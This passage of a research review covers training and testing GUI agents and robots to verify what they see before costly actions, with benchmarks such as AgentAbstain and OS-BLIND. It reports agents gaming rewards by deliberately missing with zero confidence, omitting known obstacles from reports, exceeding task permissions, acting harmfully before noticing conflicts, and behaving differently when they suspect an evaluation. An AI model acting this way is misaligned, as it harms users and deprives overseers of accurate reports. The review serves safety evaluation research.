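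A bigger penalty may not have the effect these formulas predict, because of how the training algorithm uses rewards. VeriGUI uses a common algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt (six in this case), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the six answers differ only in their verdicts, and one of them is a hallucinated success. After the division, each correct answer scores about 0.45 and the wrong one about −2.24, whether the penalty was 2 or 147.5. Because the size of the penalty cancels out, the agent learns to give whichever verdict is more likely, which is a threshold of one half. In practice, the answers also differ in their actions and predictions, so the size of the penalty still has some effect.

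In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed that this division can make a model badly overconfident. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency) was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, while accuracy was about the same.

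### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can train the agent to report how likely it is to be right, instead of building a threshold into it. They can then set the harness to require 60% confidence before opening a menu and 99.9% before deleting anything, without retraining the agent.

This works only if the reward makes honesty the best policy. A scoring rule with that property is called proper. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected penalty is

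*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*. An agent with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it says 70% and 0.30 if it says 100%. Without the squaring, it would lose 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

Training also has to reward correct answers, because an agent that is always wrong can predict its failures perfectly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that adding a point for a correct answer solves this. If an agent has probability *p* of being right and reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which rises with *p*. The result doesn't hold for the logarithmic score, which is also proper, because its penalty has no upper limit. Under that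 score, an honest agent with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19, while an agent that deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on text questions. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, it lowered the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the error fell only from 0.46 to 0.21, so an agent using unfamiliar software may lose much of the calibration it learned. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward.

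### HyperClick

*Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar reward to clicks. The model, HyperClick, outputs a point and a confidence between 0 and 1. It earns a point for using the right format, a point for hitting the target's box, and up to a point for its confidence:

confidence reward = 1 − (stated confidence − target confidence)²

The target confidence is 0 for a click outside the box. Inside, it is 1 at the centre and falls towards the edges. A click halfway between the centre and the left edge has a target of 0.61, and one on the edge has a target of about 0.14, although both clicks would work. The researchers chose this shape to give more precise clicks a higher target, and they say the target isn't meant as a probability. A harness therefore can't treat a confidence of 0.6 as a 60% chance of hitting the button.

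On ScreenSpot-Pro, the seven-billion-parameter version had a calibration error of 0.249, compared with 0.481 to 0.631 for three other models. That is a large improvement, but a gap of 25 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still too wide for deciding whether to delete something. The choice of target may explain some of the gap, and the GRPO algorithm may explain more. The researchers also tried a target of 1 anywhere in the box, which makes the confidence reward a true Brier score. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was 92.7%, one point lower than with the default target, but they did not report that version's calibration error.

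Removing the rewards for format and for hitting the target reduced accuracy to 2.1%. The model had learned to miss and state a confidence of zero, which earned it the full confidence reward.

### Stopping when the instruction doesn't fit the screen

An agent should sometimes stop even when it has found a button it could click. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with instructions that contain a mistake by the user. Some instructions contradict themselves, such as one to save a file by clicking the delete button. Others don't match the screen, such as one to click the red button when every button is blue. The right response is to stop and report the conflict.

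Their benchmark has 2,364 ordinary instructions from three collections of phone tasks. Two AI models rewrote some of these to create 1,122 self-contradictory instructions and 1,174 that conflict with the screen, and two annotators checked the results. Without special prompting, most agents acted on the flawed instructions. GPT-5 stopped for 4.4% of the self-contradictory instructions and 1.1% of those that conflicted with the screen, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped for 31.5% and 11.5%.

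Huang and colleagues' remedy, ConflictGuard, works while the agent runs, without retraining it. A prompt first tells the agent to check whether the instruction contradicts itself or the screen. ConflictGuard then compares the model's internal activations with a pattern, extracted from 600 pairs of examples, that distinguishes conflicting instructions from ordinary ones. If the match is close enough, it adds a second pattern that pushes the model towards stopping. The table gives averages for five open models.

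| Setting | Stopped at a conflict | Right action on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 6.91% | 75.77% |
| Prompt only | 28.17% | 74.84% |
| ConflictGuard | 58.63% | 73.15% |

Even a small loss on ordinary instructions matters, because they are far more common than instructions that contain a conflict. If ten instructions in a thousand contain a conflict, ConflictGuard catches about five more of them and gets about 26 more ordinary steps wrong. That is worthwhile only if acting on a conflict does at least five times as much harm as failing an ordinary step, as it often would with payments and deletions. In a small test where the conflict appeared only after several steps, ConflictGuard raised the share of conflicts handled correctly from 2% to 36%.

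The conflicts come from the user's mistakes, not the agent's. If a user says to archive a project only when it has no open tasks, an agent that misreads 8 open tasks as 0 finds no conflict and archives the project.

### Heavier penalties for worse mistakes

The nearest thing to training on stakes is a model that judges clicks on deceptive web pages. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained it to label each proposed click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive. They gave a weight of 10 to approving a deceptive click and a weight of 1 to rejecting a legitimate one. The model approved 9.75% of deceptive clicks with these weights and 27.53% with equal weights, so weighting the worse mistake more heavily changed what the model learned.

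The weight depends on the type of mistake, not on how much harm the click would do, so approving a fake download link counts the same as approving a hidden $400 subscription. The reward for a right verdict and the penalty for a wrong one are also both proportional to the model's stated confidence, so an unsure model can approve a click with almost no confidence and risk only a tiny penalty. The program that uses the model ignores this confidence and acts on the verdict alone.

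Two methods for agents that issue commands also penalise dangerous actions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) penalises any action that its security program blocks, according to the action's severity, and gives a smaller bonus for correctly referring a case to someone else. *RLVP* (2026) penalises actions that a program can recognise as wrong, such as a destructive command. A program can recognise a wrong typed command much more easily than a wrong click.

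No published method seems to train a screen agent or a robot with a penalty that matches the harm each mistake causes. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm differs between problems, applications and users. That objection is fair for general questions but weaker for payments, where the amount is usually on the page.

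### Side effects

If the penalties outweigh the reward for finishing, an agent can avoid them by doing nothing. In the *RLVP* experiments, training with penalties alone reduced task success to zero in every run. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this when their click judge guarded an agent based on UI-TARS. A two-billion-parameter judge stopped every deceptive click, but the agent's success rate fell from 43.5% to 35.5%. With a larger judge, the agent fell for a deceptive element in 1.5% of tasks, but its success rate rose to 58.0%. ConflictGuard has the same problem if it pushes the agent towards stopping on every instruction. Used this way, it reduced the share of ordinary instructions that UI-TARS handled correctly from 76.8% to 29.2%.

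VeriOS limited such losses by including many normal screens in its training. Robot developers could do something similar. Geng and colleagues' robot moves its camera before every task, and penalizing each look in its reward could train it to skip unnecessary ones.

An agent may also learn to write about checking without doing it. Huang and colleagues found agents that mentioned a conflict in their reasoning and then clicked anyway. VeriGUI's reward covers its verdict, action and prediction, but not whether its reasoning describes the screen accurately. VeriGUI learned the style of that reasoning from GPT-4o, so it could write "the previous click opened the map" out of habit, without having checked the screen. The prediction reward measures similarity to a reference text, so a vague prediction might score well even if it would also fit a screen on which the wrong project has been deleted.

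Finally, an agent may learn to recognise high stakes by their appearance. If most of the costly examples in training involve a red button or the word "Delete", the agent can do well in training by checking only when it sees those cues. It may then fail to check before clicking a Save button that overwrites a year of records. The WebGuard results suggest that this risk is real, because the trained screenshot model missed far more high-risk actions on new kinds of site than on new sites of a familiar kind.

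Developers could reduce the risk by stating the potential loss in the instruction and varying it during training, much as Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each test question. The agent would see the same screenshot several times, with a mistake sometimes costing $1 and sometimes $500. Because the screenshot stays the same, the agent could earn the best reward only by using the stated loss to decide whether to zoom in, ask or click. After deployment, the harness would have to supply that figure from a source other than the agent's own reading, such as the page's code.

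## Testing whether agents check when it matters

A test of whether training has made an agent careful has to measure three abilities separately, because an agent can be good at one and bad at the others. The agent has to perceive the screen or scene correctly, detect when it may be wrong, and check more as the stakes rise.

### What a success rate hides

Suppose three agents each attempt 100 permanent deletions. Agent A reads 95 screens correctly, never checks, and deletes the wrong project five times. Agent B reads only 80 correctly, but it zooms in when it is unsure and corrects 15 of its 20 errors. Agent C reads 95 correctly, recognizes that it is unsure about the other five, and hands those back to the user. All three succeed 95% of the time, even though B reads screens much less accurately than A and only C avoids deleting the wrong project.

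The tests in earlier sections each cover only part of the problem. ScreenSpot-Pro tests a model's visual perception, and AUROC measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. WebGuard tests whether a model recognises a high-stakes action, but not whether it then takes more care. AgentHijack doesn't separate harmful failures from harmless ones, and an agent that never did anything would look perfect in DynWeb.

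### AgentAbstain: when to hold back

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, avoid that last problem by pairing tasks. Each of their 263 pairs has one version that the agent should carry out and one that it should not, with a single detail changed between them, such as a missing name or a broken tool. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

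To score a run, a program searches the log for actions that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A language model then judges whether the agent abstained in its final answer, either by refusing or by asking for clarification.

The 17 models scored between 33.0% (GPT-4o) and 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, they carried out 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but held back on only 59.1% of those they should not have. No model scored above 53.3% on the pairs about high-stakes actions. Liu and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2026, so it does not cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

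The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved such an action and 61.8% of information-only tasks. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two groups contain different tasks and many changes are easy to undo. Varying the stakes of a single task would be a more convincing test.

Some agents also noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them. When the reason to hold back emerged during the task, 74% of failures happened after the agent had received the relevant information from a tool. A test should therefore record both whether the agent checked and whether the check changed its action.

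AgentAbstain's agents work through tool calls instead of screenshots, so it doesn't test vision. Its closest link to verification is a group of tasks in which two sources disagree. In one, a file's label dates it to 2024, while a registry lists the approved version as 2025. This group was the hardest, with an average score of 28%. An agent whose screenshot and accessibility tree disagree has to make the same kind of decision.

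### OS-BLIND: ordinary instructions that lead to harm

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested agents that work from screenshots. Their benchmark, OS-BLIND, has 300 desktop tasks with instructions that sound harmless but cause harm if the agent just follows them. In some tasks the danger is on the screen, such as a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In others the harm comes from the agent's action, such as forwarding an outsider a document that contains passwords. An agent that opens a fake login page still counts as safe unless it enters a password there.

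For the 50 pop-up tasks, the click coordinates show whether the agent accepted the offer. GPT-4o judged the other 250 tasks using written descriptions of the harmful outcome, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human experts.

The open models did harm on more than 90% of tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 73%, and Claude 4.5 Opus on 48%. On the pop-up tasks alone, Sonnet did harm on 94% and Opus on 44%. When GPT-5 planned the work and Sonnet carried out the steps, the overall rate rose from 73% to 92.7%. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the planner splitting a task into small steps that each look harmless.

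These rates can be higher than the risk of a single run, because each agent tried every task three times and a task counted as harmful if any of the three runs did harm. Sonnet's 73% could mean that anywhere from 24% to 73% of its individual runs did harm.

When the Claude models refused, they mostly did so within the first few steps, and they rarely became cautious again later. They also refused more often when the researchers rewrote the instructions to be openly malicious. Their caution seems to have depended more on the wording of the request than on what was on the screen just before the harmful click.

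OS-BLIND doesn't pair each task with a safe version, so an agent that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero. An agent too weak to finish the task would also look safe. The harm rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that misread a web address from one that read it correctly but missed the danger. Researchers could tell these cases apart by having the model transcribe the address after the run.

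### GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces

The more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports results from testing agents on tasks in realistic applications for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the tasks confusing on purpose, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but left a safe way to complete each one. It counted "misaligned outcomes", meaning unintended consequences such as a leak of private data or an unauthorised purchase.

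OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
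| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(Some rates exceed the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated each one only over tasks where that outcome was possible.)

The policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra only a little, which suggests that Astra had learned in training much of what Sol needed instructions for. As a result, the gap between the models is much smaller under the conditions users get. Astra also did better than Sol on OSWorld 2.0, so it probably didn't become safer by getting less done.

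The table can't show why the remaining errors happened. An agent may buy the wrong item because it misread one of two similar listings, misunderstood the request or ignored a spending limit. The table also leaves out how often the agents asked for confirmation needlessly and how many trials there were. The number of trials matters for the zeros, since even 100 trials without a destructive action would be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

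OpenAI ran further tests for "dots", a set of always-on agents that use Astra. In one, the agent's permissions or task scope changed partway through, and the agent responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. It did worse when permissions changed across a chain of tasks without anyone telling it. With five tasks between the first and last, 8.6% of runs had a moderate violation, such as an edit to a shared document that went beyond the task. With ten, 19.7% did. None of the violations was severe.

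*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the successors to GPT-6 Astra did about as well as it did on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. If an agent can't open an invoice and doesn't say so, the user may assume that the agent checked the amount. Because an agent's report may be incomplete, a test of verification has to take its evidence from the log of actions.

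### Matched episodes

None of these tests varies both the clarity of the image and the severity of a mistake while keeping the task the same. A better test could use four versions of one episode. In each, a user asks an agent to delete "atlas-test" from a list of projects that also contains "atlas". The names are in large print in two versions and, in the other two, so small that the agent must zoom in to read them reliably. At each print size, a line at the top of the page states that deleted projects stay in the trash for 30 days in one version and that deletion is permanent in the other. That line has to be easy to read in every version so that the agent can always tell whether a mistake could be undone.

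The test would need many such sets, built on different pages and buttons, so that an agent can't do well by reacting only to the word "Delete". Producing enough seems feasible, since Liu and colleagues generated their paired tasks automatically, and three annotators judged between 94% and 98% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed.

The same episodes can then measure each ability:

- **Seeing:** The harness blocks all checks and records which project the agent would delete.
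- **Knowing when it may be wrong:** The harness records the agent's confidence in that choice and compares it with whether the choice was right.
- **Responding to the stakes:** The harness allows checks and records whether the agent acts at once, checks first or stops.

After the run, the researcher can ask the agent whether the deletion was permanent. If it can't answer correctly, it failed to notice the stakes. If it answers correctly but clicked without checking, it noticed the stakes and ignored them, which needs a different fix.

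### Scoring by cost

A score should add the expected loss from mistakes to the cost of checking. Suppose the agent picks the wrong project once in 1,000 clear episodes and once in 10 unclear ones. A mistake costs $1 if it is reversible and $100 if it isn't. As in the earlier example, a check costs $0.05, catches 80% of errors and wrongly stops 10% of correct actions, and each wrongful stop costs $1.

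The table shows how often five imaginary agents check in each version, and what they cost per 1,000 actions. The "equal mix" has 250 actions of each type. The "everyday mix" is a guess at ordinary use, with 800 clear and reversible actions, 50 clear and irreversible, 140 unclear and reversible, and 10 unclear and irreversible.

| Agent | Clear, reversible | Clear, irreversible | Unclear, reversible | Unclear, irreversible | Cost, equal mix | Cost, everyday mix |
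|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $2,550 | $120 |
| Checks everywhere | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | $655 | $172 |
| Checks only when unsure | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | $600 | $50 |
| Checks only when stakes are high | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | $603 | $45 |
| Responds to both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | $585 | $41 |

When a test has equal numbers of each type of action, checking before every action looks almost as good as the best policy. In the everyday mix of actions, it does worse than never checking, because most of the checks are on clicks that rarely go wrong. Researchers should therefore weight the results by how often each type of action occurs in use.

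Evaluators should also report check rates. In the equal mix, the agent that responds only to uncertainty and the agent that responds only to stakes incur nearly the same loss, although they behave very differently.

The best pattern of checking depends on how much mistakes cost. If an irreversible mistake cost $500 instead of $100, it would be worth checking the clear, irreversible actions too. Handing the ten unclear, irreversible actions back to the user would cost even less than checking them, at $0.90 each instead of $2.14. This would lower the total in the everyday mix from $41 to $29. Researchers should also list the worst outcomes separately, because an average can hide them.

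### Rare errors and injected faults

Severe errors are hard to measure because good agents rarely make them. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised only 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A researcher would need roughly 23,500 episodes per agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a severe error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level.

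Measuring how often an agent checks takes far fewer episodes because checks are common. By the same standard, about 42 episodes per version are enough to detect a rise in the check rate from 40% when a mistake is reversible to 70% when it isn't. But a high check rate doesn't show that the checks work, so the test also has to include errors for the agent to catch.

Researchers can inject perception errors, for example by altering a digit in the screenshot or shifting the coordinates of a click. If an agent naturally misreads one screen in 1,000, a hundred ordinary episodes will probably contain no misreadings, but injecting one error into each gives researchers a hundred to test. If the agent catches 80 of them, multiplying its natural error rate by the 20% it misses gives an estimate of one uncaught error in 5,000 screens.

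This estimate can be far too optimistic. An injected fault often affects only the first image, so a second look reveals it, but the agent may repeat a natural misreading. If the agent catches only 10% of its natural errors, the true rate is about one in 1,100. Artificial blur can also alert an agent to a possible error, even if it would misread a sharp image without any doubt.

A more reliable method is to run the model with checks blocked, collect the screens it misreads, and build the test from those. The collection would have to be repeated for each new model, since different models make different mistakes. The test also needs a separate set of screens that the model reads correctly, to measure false alarms.

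### When the agent recognises the test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects that the stakes are fake. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of being aware that it is in an evaluation.

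An agent that suspects a test could be more careful because it expects to be graded, or more careless because it assumes nothing real is at risk. Matched episodes reduce this problem but don't remove it. The four versions look almost the same and should arouse similar suspicion, although the line about permanent deletion may look like a trap. An agent that checks everything whenever it suspects a test would also show no response to the stakes, even if it responds to them in real use. Researchers can compare how often the agent mentions a test in its reasoning for each version, but it may suspect one without writing that down.

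Basing test episodes on real work helps make them realistic. For its coding simulation, OpenAI took past tasks by its employees and had each model continue from a point in the record. Another model then tried to tell Astra's simulated continuation from the original, and it mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol over all tasks and 57% fewer on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation, so openly stated suspicion of being tested doesn't explain the improvement.

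### Robots

Trials with a real robot are slow, and failures can break things. Guardian had 60 trials in each condition. Even if a robot spilled nothing in that many trials, its true spill rate could be almost 5%.

A matched test could measure whether a robot checks before moving a glass of water. The water is dyed in some versions, to make it easy to see, and colourless in others. The glass stands next to either a sponge or a laptop. The laptop can be a broken one, since the robot can't tell from its camera that it is worthless. The researcher records whether the robot makes a small test lift or starts a fast movement, and can then halt the trial before anything spills. For an agent that works on a screen, a test harness can similarly block the final click after the agent has committed to it.

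In simulation, researchers can run thousands of trials, know exactly what is in the scene, and easily inject faults, such as turning the camera one degree or deleting the depth readings from a glass. But simulated glass and water may be easier to recognise than glass and water in a real kitchen. The failure detectors SAFE (on new tasks) and I-FailSense also did worse on real robots than in simulation.

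Researchers can use simulation to find the conditions in which a robot most often fails to check, then repeat a few dozen of those episodes with real objects. If the robot test-lifts 90% of the glasses it is unsure about in simulation but only half of the real ones, the simulated damage rate is probably too low.
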